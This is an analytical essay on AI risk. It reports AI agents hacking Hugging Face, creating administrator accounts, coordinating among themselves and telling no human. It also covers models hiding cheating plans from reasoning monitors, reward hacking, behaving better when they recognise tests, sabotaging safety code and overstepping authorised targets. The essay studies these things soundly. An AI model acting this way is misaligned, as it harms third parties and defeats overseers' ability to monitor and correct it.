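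In the LessWrong comments on *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader argued that power was more likely to end up with a few people, or with plainly misaligned AI, than to slip away from everyone. A co-author replied that investors may already have little idea what their shares are doing, and that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in their companies. The co-author expected human control to start breaking down with the rights of AI systems. The reader answered that companies still work largely in their shareholders' interests, asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and requested a concrete story in which power passes to AI rather than to rich people or dictators. The request is reasonable, and the paper is rather abstract on this point.

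Kulveit and colleagues mention a historical case from Beren Millidge. English landowners held most of the wealth and political power at the start of the industrial revolution, but lost their dominance to factory owners as industry became a new source of wealth. The comparison with AI is limited, because many landowners stayed rich and were replaced by other humans.

The critic's other main point is that the leaders of the most powerful countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers what was going to happen. There might be only a few dozen such leaders, and they would have strong reasons to cooperate if the advisers warned that they were about to lose control. The critic guesses that if AI reliably did what people wanted, total human disempowerment would be a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

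Kulveit replies that people shouldn't assume a future AI will represent them faithfully. A powerful company or government will probably have built it, and weaker AI will already have changed what that company or government wants. This is a serious worry for ordinary citizens, but the argument is weaker when applied to the people who run the company or government.

The critic also tries to make the best case for the other side. Most people might prefer AI that flatters them and calls their choices sensible, so companies would stop selling the truthful kind. Only a minority would hear warnings, and everyone else would treat the warnings as political attacks. The critic found this scenario more convincing than expected but still unlikely, partly because AI companies would want truthful models for their own use. A LessWrong commenter adds that an AI that follows people's preferences can't be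 relied on to make them wise, because it may never challenge a comfortable belief if the user prefers not to question it.

If the critic is right, the more likely outcome is that a small group of people keeps control while everyone else loses it. For almost everyone, this might be as bad as losing control to AI. But it would not strictly refute premise 1, because humans would still be in charge.

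### Whether people could win control back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues both describe changes that only reinforce themselves, while people hardly resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly over AI, and won limits on its use. Jedlička expects stronger reactions as AI spreads, especially because many of the workers it threatens are highly skilled and may be good at organising.

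Such resistance could change what happens, but these examples also support the opposing argument. The British government made machine-breaking punishable by death and sent thousands of soldiers against the textile workers. The screenwriters won largely because the studios couldn't make films without them. Kulveit and colleagues would expect people to lose this kind of bargaining power, and they add that AI surveillance might let governments stop a protest before it began.

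Past automation is mildly reassuring. About 40 per cent of American workers had farm jobs in 1900 and fewer than 2 per cent do now, yet far more Americans can vote. But people who left farming found other work that employers needed done. Nobody knows whether governments would have stayed as responsive if those workers had not found it.

Permanence is the weakest part of the argument, because Sienicki and Sienicki count people as disempowered only if they can no longer realistically recover their influence. One reason they might be unable to, given in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), is that people who leave everything to AI lose the skills they would need to take charge again. A bank that had dismissed its loan officers 20 years earlier could not quickly go back to using people. But it could train new ones, so losing skills makes recovery slow and expensive rather than impossible.

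Competition between countries is a better reason. A country that limits AI to protect its people may become poorer and weaker than one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard most such limits as stopgaps unless many countries adopt them. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, though they think people can still intervene.

A slow process gives people time to notice and respond. The critic considers this a good reason to leave most of the work until later, when people will understand the problem better and have better AI to help. But people may not respond even when they have time. Climate change has been gradual and well understood for decades, and global emissions have kept rising because each country gains from burning fossil fuels while others bear much of the harm.

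However, Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion requires that people lose control almost everywhere and never regain it, although countries differ greatly in their laws, politics and use of AI. If even one large country kept people in charge and stayed strong enough to defend itself, humanity would not have lost control for good.

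## How well people understand and control present systems

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked, but present systems don't always do so. In the summer of 2026, several broke into other organisations' computers without being told to, and none of them was a superintelligence. People regained control in every case that the companies have made public, so premise 1 still holds, but it now depends on such failures staying small enough to reverse. Whether they do depends partly on how well developers understand their systems.

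### Why the systems are hard to understand

Programmers can usually trace a fault in an ordinary program to particular lines of code and correct them, but a trained network has no such lines. In an interview with Mounk, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares points out that when Sydney threatened a reporter, nobody could find and switch off an instruction to threaten reporters. Developers understand the procedure that adjusts the weights but not how the resulting weights produce behavior, much as a dog breeder can select for friendliness without knowing which genes cause it.

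Small changes in training can therefore have wide and surprising effects. Owain Evans, director of the research group Truthful AI, and his team gave a language model narrow extra training, and it began praising dictators and offering malicious advice, according to BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI’s safety cracks widen*. In the team's best-known experiment, the extra training data was computer code with hidden security flaws, unrelated to politics.

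Researchers can partly explain how an AI model reaches its answers. A model produces many thousands of intermediate numbers as it works, and some patterns in them correspond to recognisable ideas, such as a city or a rhyme. In March 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how these patterns led to particular answers. When one model added 36 and 59, for example, it used two routes at once, one to estimate the total and the other to find the last digit. But the team found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and even those explanations covered only part of the computation.

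When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, but it had used a different method.

The reasoning that models write out before answering can leave out important influences on the answer, so it is less useful for checking them than it seems. In another Anthropic study from 2025, researchers slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. Only weeks earlier, in its technical report on the July attack, OpenAI had made monitoring its models' reasoning part of its plan for preventing another attack.

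Written reasoning can still be very informative. Most of what people know about why agents attacked Hugging Face comes from what the agents wrote during the attack, and many wrote openly about cheating.

Developers also rely on tests, but a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* warned that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model wrote in about 13 per cent of transcripts that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising tests, the model behaved worse in some cases.

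Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share b of real tasks, recognises a share t of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. Testers will then measure a rate of misbehaviour of

(1 − t) × b.

If b is 5 per cent and t is 80 per cent, they will measure only 1 per cent. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, because a model that cheats to get a high score may look worse in a test than in a job where nobody is keeping score. The agents in the July attack misbehaved even though they knew they were taking a test.

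### How scores can reward cheating

If a trick gets the same score as honest work, reinforcement learning strengthens both. Suppose that honest work passes an automatic check 10 per cent of the time, cheating passes 90 per cent of the time, and the model cheats in 1 per cent of its attempts. If each round of training makes the next attempts resemble the successful ones from the last round, the odds of cheating rise ninefold every time:

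1/99 → 9/99 → 81/99 → 729/99.

Over three rounds, the share of attempts that involve cheating rises from 1 per cent to about 8, 45 and then 88 per cent. Real training changes the weights far more gradually, but in the same direction. Impossible tasks are the worst case because honest work never passes, so the model can learn only from successful cheats.

Developers can penalise a model for cheating only when they detect it. In 2025 OpenAI researchers used one model to monitor another's reasoning, and penalised the monitored model when it wrote that it was planning to cheat. With enough of this training, the monitored model learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning and still cheated fairly often. Christiano has the same worry about current models, which he and Wiblin say sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly.

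Human judges can catch some tricks that automatic checks miss. Christiano helped invent the method of training models on human ratings, but he tells BetaKit, in *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, that the method is extremely difficult to scale and "will probably break down at some point". A rater can't reward the better of two proofs if both are too hard to follow.

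### The Hugging Face incident

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents behaved. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied records of about 1,300 agents, including the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI's own report covers a longer period.

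The trouble began in May, during ordinary training, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried to break into an internal service to get the files. Within a week, other agents were using the same service to leave each other notes asking for missing files. By 26 May, some had reached the internet without permission, and a team inside OpenAI had noticed.

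On 27 June a security alert led staff to the notes and to the agents writing them, but the people on call decided the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The managers responsible for such incidents did not yet understand that agents were communicating with each other, or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

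The July tests required tens of thousands of agents to break into sample programs. Each agent had to exploit one specified weakness, which the test designers estimate was impossible in 30 to 40 per cent of cases. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do. About 95 per cent of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

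On 8 July an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help on a board that other agents could see. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent with a large remaining budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed parts of the work on to others. The agents developed rules for claiming a job, vetoing a plan and settling conflicts, though the rules did not always work. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the rest.

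About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to learn how their test would be scored. They gained access to its production systems and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of its code. They had already worked out answers that would pass, but they believed that a scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had obtained its answer in a forbidden way. OpenAI used no such scorer, so they could have received full marks without the attack.

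Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One justified going ahead with "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent, however, called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the other agents for permission to email a researcher requesting access to some data, and dropped the idea when one of them vetoed it as manipulation. But of all the agents Wijk and colleagues studied, only three to six considered telling a person what was going on, and none did.

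### How OpenAI found out

Most of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, before they had finished. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended them, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July, and on 16 July it announced that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

On 19 July an alert showed OpenAI that agents had gained administrator control of part of its own research computers. While investigating, staff found login details taken from Hugging Face, and on 20 July they realised that the two companies were probably looking into the same incident. OpenAI stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model.

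OpenAI took 12 days to discover that its agents had built a new message board and attacked another company. By then, about ten weeks had passed since agents first left each other notes. The agents had made little effort to hide from people, and a group that tried to hide might have gone undetected for much longer.

The investigation has serious limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July, which excluded the earlier warnings and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what the investigators published, though they say it removed nothing important without telling readers. A commenter on the LessWrong edition, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, objected to these terms and wanted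 outsiders to have the kind of access that American air-accident investigators get.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to side with whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the model had lied to them, but said they could not rule it out. If people already need AI to find out what AI has done, they will also need a way to check the AI that investigates.

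### Other incidents

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 had published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

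The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 122 test runs, all of them in 10 of the runs. That is about 8 per cent of runs, but with a sample this small the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 15 per cent. The rate in ordinary use may be quite different, but even a much lower rate would produce many incidents if companies ran millions of agents.

### How much control people lost

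The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control as a situation in which people have no clear way to regain it. OpenAI could stop the tests and shut down the model, and it did so once it knew what was happening, so the July attack was a partial loss of control. The attack fits the European Union's broader definition better, which is based on whether people can reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For several days nobody was effectively directing these agents, although OpenAI could have switched them off. On Stix and colleagues' scale, the attack was probably more than a deviation, because OpenAI had to rebuild important systems, but well short of a strict loss of control.

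BetaKit quotes Christiano, who compares the incident with a takeover attempt, as agreeing that the harm so far has been "very small-scale". The records support his view that, unlike in a takeover attempt, the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim to take over completely. The agents often wrote about getting past automatic security checks but very rarely about avoiding detection by people, and they seem to have been aiming only for a passing score. This is only mildly reassuring, because they had little reason to treat people as obstacles when hardly anybody was trying to stop them. Under OpenAI's terms, the investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

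Christiano worries more about the same behaviour in more capable models. In an interview summarised by thezvi in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he says that a similar incident with a much later model could be hard to recover from, partly because a company might not be able to afford to undo the damage. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

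Others see the attack as a testing accident. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that needed an unlikely combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that led other agents astray, and says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists further points for this view: a hacking test naturally suggests hacking to a model, OpenAI may have set up the test badly, and Hugging Face used another AI model to work out what happened, which could count as a success for AI in defence.

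These points explain why nothing stopped the agents sooner, and they are good reasons not to expect the same from an ordinary chatbot. They don't fully explain why the agents went so far. The first warnings, in May, involved a spreadsheet and a missing scientific file, not a hacking test. Impossible tasks are not rare outside tests either, since people often ask for things that can't be done with the information they provide. Even where security was careless, it is still important to know which agents will take advantage of it.

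Astral Codex Ten also rejects the idea that the agents were harmless because they were only doing what OpenAI had told them to do. In the best-known thought experiment about misalignment, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips, and it too is following its instructions. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks misalignment requires malice. But the thought experiment also assumes that nobody can stop the AI, and people stopped these agents without much difficulty once they knew about them.

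The safeguards on public products offer less protection than they might seem to, because companies run their most capable models internally first, often for months and sometimes with those safeguards turned off.

### Whether agents can copy themselves

In July the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's computers, but the models behind them were running at OpenAI, so the agents could do nothing more once their runs ended. An agent that had copied its model's weights to computers elsewhere would be much harder to stop.

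In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides self-replication into four parts: getting money and computers, obtaining a copy of the model's weights, starting the copy on a new machine, and keeping it running. The tests cover 20 types of task. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of these types, but on only 9 when given their hardest versions. Models could rent computers and write programs that spread, but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping a copy running for long. The institute concluded that none of the models it tested was a credible threat.

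Progress since then has been fast. The institute reported in late 2025 that success on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent. It still doubted that an attempt would succeed in the real world, where the steps have to work in sequence and defenders can interfere. If an agent had to complete four steps and had a 60 per cent chance at each, its chance of completing them all would be

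0.6^4 ≈ 13 per cent.

An agent that could retry a failed step without anyone noticing would do much better. These results are for models from 2025 or earlier, and hacking ability has improved a great deal since.

The *International AI Safety Report* similarly judged in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it. That judgement predates the summer's incidents and GPT-6 Astra, so it can't settle whether this is still true. The incidents don't refute it, because none of them left people without a way to regain control. They do show that present systems can and will work together in large numbers without permission, which would have been harder to argue from the evidence available in February.

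### Evidence that alignment methods work

Some alignment methods, the training and other techniques developers use to make models behave as intended, have large measured effects. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to recall written rules against deception and reason about them before acting. In tests designed to tempt models to break the rules, this training reduced the share of cases in which o3 secretly did so from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which the researchers found explained part of the improvement, though apparently not all of it.

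In a November 2025 Anthropic study, researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, and its behaviour also got worse elsewhere. When they asked it to help with code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time. They then repeated the training with one change, telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. The likely explanation is that a model trained to do something it believes is forbidden becomes more willing to do other forbidden things. If so, developers can limit the damage even when they can't find every flaw in their scoring.

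The July records contain some weaker evidence of the same kind. The agent that stayed out of the attack and the one that vetoed the email both acted on ethical grounds, despite strong pressure from the task and from hundreds of other agents. Training had presumably given them some restraint, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active at the height of the attack joined in.

OpenAI also shut down the research model, along with others derived from it, within a week of linking it to the attack, and moved its weights to restricted storage. This counts against the view that companies will never give up a valuable system, but the model was a prototype that OpenAI had never planned to sell, and shutting it down disrupted no customers. A model that did much of the company's research and protected its computers would be harder to switch off.

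## Reasons to doubt that present methods lead to superintelligence

According to premise 2 of the argument for calm, present methods will not produce a superintelligence soon. People who accept this often cite well-known critics of today's AI, but those critics make different claims:

1. Scaling alone will not be enough. Bigger networks, more data and more computation will not produce a superintelligence unless researchers also find better designs or training.
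2. Present methods will not be enough, even with years of refinement.
3. No method will be enough soon, because whatever has to replace present methods is also far away.

Claim 1 gives premise 2 little support, because AI companies already do much more than scale. If true, claim 2 would establish premise 2. The conclusion that the danger is distant also requires claim 3.

### What the best-known critics believe

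Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, makes claim 2. In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), he calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His company is developing world models, which learn to predict what will happen around them, including the effects of their own actions. In January 2025 he predicted a new kind of AI architecture within three to five years. He also thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown. TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, quotes him as saying that centralised control of AI is the biggest danger.

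Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, also makes claim 2. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. He wants systems that learn from the results of their own actions for as long as they run.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, holds a view between claims 1 and 2. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*), he argued that models generalise much worse than people do, and that the present approach would keep improving for a while and then stall. He guessed that a system able to learn as people do, and then surpass them, was 5 to 20 years away.

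François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills. He thinks neural networks need to be combined with a search for short programs that explain the data. In 2025 he cut his forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued for adding explicit symbols and rules to neural networks. When models began solving problems by writing and running programs, he counted it as support for his view. If he is right about that, present methods already include part of what he asked for. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*.

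Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought agents had serious weaknesses, but that researchers could fix them with a lot of work, so his view is closest to claim 1.

These critics give much less support to Claim 3, and several of them are building replacements for present methods. A person can also reject present methods as a route to superintelligence and still be alarmed. In *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, Shapira interviews Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, who expects a different, more brain-like kind of AI to produce a ruthless superintelligence.

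### The AAAI survey

Many researchers doubt that scaling will lead to AGI. In a survey of 475 people in a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI (AAAI 2025). Of the respondents, 67 per cent were academics and 19 per cent worked in companies (van der Weij, *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*).

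The survey's wording is ambiguous. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* takes it to mean adding computing power and data to current models, which would make the result evidence for claim 1. But "current AI approaches" could include reinforcement learning and agents, and respondents who read it that way were saying something closer to claim 2. Neither reading includes a date, so the result is not a forecast.

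A panel of 24 experienced researchers worked on the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, they found that existing systems were weak at long-term planning, causal reasoning and dealing with the physical world, could not learn continuously, and had no human-like memory of particular events. They were judging models at least 18 months older than GPT-6 Astra. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts more recently, in April and May 2026, but asked when AGI would arrive, not whether present methods would lead to it.

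### Diminishing returns from scale

The doubts about scaling alone have a mathematical basis. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model's loss, the average prediction penalty that pretraining lowers. They found that loss fell with the amount of training computation, C, roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05).

Ten times as much computation cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation.

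In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that this smooth curve, which companies had treated as proof that scaling works, also shows how inefficient scaling is. A company can find ten times as much money for its next model, and perhaps a hundred times as much for a later one, but not a million times as much.

However, loss is a poor measure of ability. Most pieces of text are either easy to predict or a matter of chance, so very few depend on hard reasoning. Suppose the average penalty is 2, and one piece in a thousand is the key step of a difficult argument, with a penalty of 5. A model that learned to predict every such step perfectly would cut its average loss by 0.005, or a quarter of one per cent. GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations takes nearly 1,700 times as much computation, but by the 2020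 formula its loss should be only about 31 per cent lower. Recent models are more capable than GPT-3 by far more than one would expect from that drop in loss.

OpenAI still finds loss informative. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that the company has published its base models' perplexity, which is calculated from loss, over time and suggested it as a measure of progress.

Much of the gain since GPT-3 came from reinforcement learning, extra computation when answering, and better algorithms, none of which the 2020 law covers. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued, better algorithms alone would provide the millionfold saving in about 13 years.

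Ord thinks reinforcement learning is inefficient too. A pass-or-fail score gives a model at most one bit of information per attempt, even if the attempt took hours, whereas in pretraining the model learns a little from every piece of text. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, argues that reinforcement learning has an advantage, because nearly all of the little information it provides is relevant. A model that copies worked solutions, he says, has to match every word, including the many that don't matter (*AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel, 2026; summarised by 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*).

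Ord expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027, according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his work. Christiano, quoted in BetaKit, agrees that the present pace can't last indefinitely but sees "really no evidence" that it will slow in the next four years. Diminishing returns support claim 1 well but claim 2 only weakly, because developers keep finding other things to improve.

### Learning continually from experience

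A more direct argument for claim 2 is that present systems lack some ability a superintelligence would need, and that refining them will not provide it. The most common example is continual learning. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it starts each task with no more experience than it had at the start of the last one. Patel called this "a huge bottleneck" in June 2025.

Developers could keep updating the weights, but a model that learns this way tends to forget. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten and also took part in the September conversation, says that after several hundred small updates a model starts to lose general abilities. Reinforcement learning does less damage because it barely changes the weights, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. Millidge adds that a base model eventually stops improving however long its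 developers train it, so they have to start again with a new one.

The usual reply is that the weights may not have to change, because a model can also learn from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* presents the optimists' case that if six months of experience on the job could fit into the window, the model might not need to store it anywhere else. Chiang's *Decomposing OpenAI chief scientist on continual learning* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards this kind of learning as the core of what the company is building. Amodei's view is similar. thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* paraphrases him as placing learning from context between human short-term and long-term learning.

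A person who reads and hears 2,000 words an hour takes in about 2 million words, or about 2.7 million tokens, in six months of full-time work. Some models already have context windows of about a million tokens, so a window large enough to hold all of this is not far beyond present models. But an agent that writes 50 tokens a second fills a million-token window in less than six hours. To work for months, it has to keep replacing its records with summaries, and a summary may omit a detail that matters later.

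Companies can also retrain more often. O'Neill says the company Cursor evaluates a new version of its coding model every five hours and deploys it only if it has improved. All three guests expect the gap between new models to shrink from months to days and eventually hours. The distinction between retraining and continual learning would then matter much less.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel still thinks that models lack basic learning abilities that office work needs, and that people are therefore wrong to think GPT-6 could automate all of it. But he no longer thinks this weakness will hold AI back for long. Early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects it by 2030, mainly because he thinks AI will soon do AI research.

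### Learning from few examples

People also learn from far less data than AI models do. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person meets about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while developers train the leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. That is between fifty thousand and a million times as many. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times as much data as the teenager has seen since birth.

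Some people object that evolution did most of the training beforehand. The essay argues that the human genome, at about 3 gigabytes, is far too small to hold the equivalent of a large model's weights, which take up terabytes. Evolution might have found a good way of learning, but each brain still has to do the learning itself.

Bigger models need less data, so one might hope to close the gap by making them bigger. The scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 suggests otherwise. For a model with N weights trained on D tokens, they fitted

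L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

where E, A and B are constants. When developers divide their computation between size and data in the best way, the size term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term at all, so its data term could be 1.82 times as big for the same loss. The data could then shrink by a factor of

1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

Even an infinitely large model would therefore reduce the data needed by less than a factor of ten, while the gap between models and people is a factor of at least fifty thousand. This is a strong argument that making present models bigger will not let them learn as efficiently as people. It doesn't rule out a better training method, because the formula describes only the kind of model that the researchers tested. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* concludes that AI will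 probably need new paradigms to solve this problem.

Models may not need to learn as efficiently as people, though. Nobody would pay to train a programmer who had to read every public program on the internet first, but a company can train a model that way because it pays once and spreads the cost over billions of uses. This works best for common tasks, where the company can buy enough examples from experts, and worst for jobs that keep producing new problems. Even so, a model that learns slowly in training may learn quickly once it starts a task, and the ARC-AGI results below are good evidence that some now do.

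### Understanding the physical world

LeCun argues that text contains too little information about the world, and that AI has to learn from something like vision. Part of his case is that a four-year-old has taken in roughly as much data by sight, about 10^14 bytes, as there is in all the text used to train a large language model. The estimate for the child assumes about 16,000 waking hours and optic nerves that carry perhaps 2 megabytes a second.

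This argument fits badly with the previous one. If children learn well because they see so much, they are not such efficient learners after all. People blind from birth have the same general intelligence as anyone else, so vision can't be essential to it, although they still touch things and move around.

Robots are the best evidence for LeCun's view. A person can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours, so the machinery is good enough for much useful work. Yet companies have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, and their robots still can't do complex, open-ended tasks. Ege Erdil, whom Patel interviewed in November 2026, expects AI to control robots well enough by the end of 2027 to fold laundry at roughly human speed. That would be progress, but repairing a power station is much harder.

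Developers train most agents in simulated environments, and skills learned there may not work elsewhere, a problem researchers call the sim-to-real gap. In September, Patel asked his three guests why there might still be no explosion of superintelligence by 2036. Millidge suggested that AI might do brilliantly on every benchmark and still never cross this gap.

Patel discussed the same gap with Christiano in November. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. He expects a superintelligence to be good at learning from real-world experience, so it presumably would not need to practise everything beforehand.

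The July attack partly supports him, because OpenAI's agents, trained on artificial tasks, broke into a real company's computers. But those computers are the part of the real world most like a simulation, since commands run immediately and an agent can try again after most failures. A chemist or a diplomat gets slower and less reliable feedback, and may get only one attempt. If a system needs real experience of such work to become good at it, it could not become superintelligent in a narrow sense until it had some, though it might be dangerous well before then.

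### Reliability over long tasks

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps. LeCun made an argument of this kind in 2023 against models that produce their answers one piece at a time. This argument assumes that mistakes are permanent. If the agent notices and repairs nine-tenths of its mistakes, its chance of success rises to about 90 per cent. Models have become much better at checking their own work since 2023, and they can now complete some tasks that take a skilled person many hours.

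They are much less reliable than such results might suggest. In 2025 Ord found that METR's results for agents roughly fitted a simple model, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. Suppose that an agent succeeds at half of all tasks that take a person 16 hours, about the longest that METR can measure well. The length of task at which it succeeds with probability p is then

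16 hours × ln(p) / ln(0.5).

This is about 5 hours for a success rate of 80 per cent, but only 14 minutes for 99 per cent. An employer who needs 99 per cent success will have to check nearly everything. But under the model, the 14 minutes doubles whenever the 16 hours does, so the model gives no reason to think that reliability has stopped improving.

John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, says in the September conversation that each new model seems astonishing at first and rather dull after some use. He thinks this cycle may repeat more often than people expect, because models still lack judgement in research and engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra may be an example, since Mowshowitz found it more intelligent than earlier models but worse in many of the ways that made them useful.

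An agent can also fail by doing more than it was asked to do. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test with difficult or impossible tasks. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and that Astra never did. But in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment more often than Sol. OpenAI's test was therefore a poor guide to how the models would behave in the institute's simulation, although it was good evidence about the kind of situation it tested.

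### Judgement where nothing can check the answer automatically

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can score the answer. In mathematics, for instance, AI can produce many problems, and developers can train only on the solutions that pass a check. They have no such check for whether a business strategy is good or a scientific question is promising.

Being able to check the results of a task may not be enough for fast progress either. Computer use, such as ordering a product from a website, is easy to score, yet it has improved more slowly than programming. Patel argues that this is because a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of a model can attempt it at once from the same starting point. A developer can copy a piece of software a thousand times, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that tried to check out on its site. Developers can build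 imitation websites instead, but this takes a lot of human work. Computer use has still continued to improve, and OpenAI calls Astra the best computer-use model in the world.

In mathematics, AI has done far better than most sceptics expected. OpenAI says one of its models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Patel says this took 88 hours. Ord replies that finding proofs is only part of mathematics, and sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields. Patel agrees, but thinks this makes the result more impressive, because the model solved such a famous problem without those abilities.

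O'Neill thinks the missing ability is important in AI research too. AI can work on research that has a clear, measurable goal. But Alec Radford, then at OpenAI, wasn't trying to improve a known score when he decided to train a network to predict the next piece of a large body of text. Other laboratories at the time were trying to reach general intelligence through games. O'Neill suspects that present methods might need several new ideas of that kind, and that AI built with present methods might be unable to produce them.

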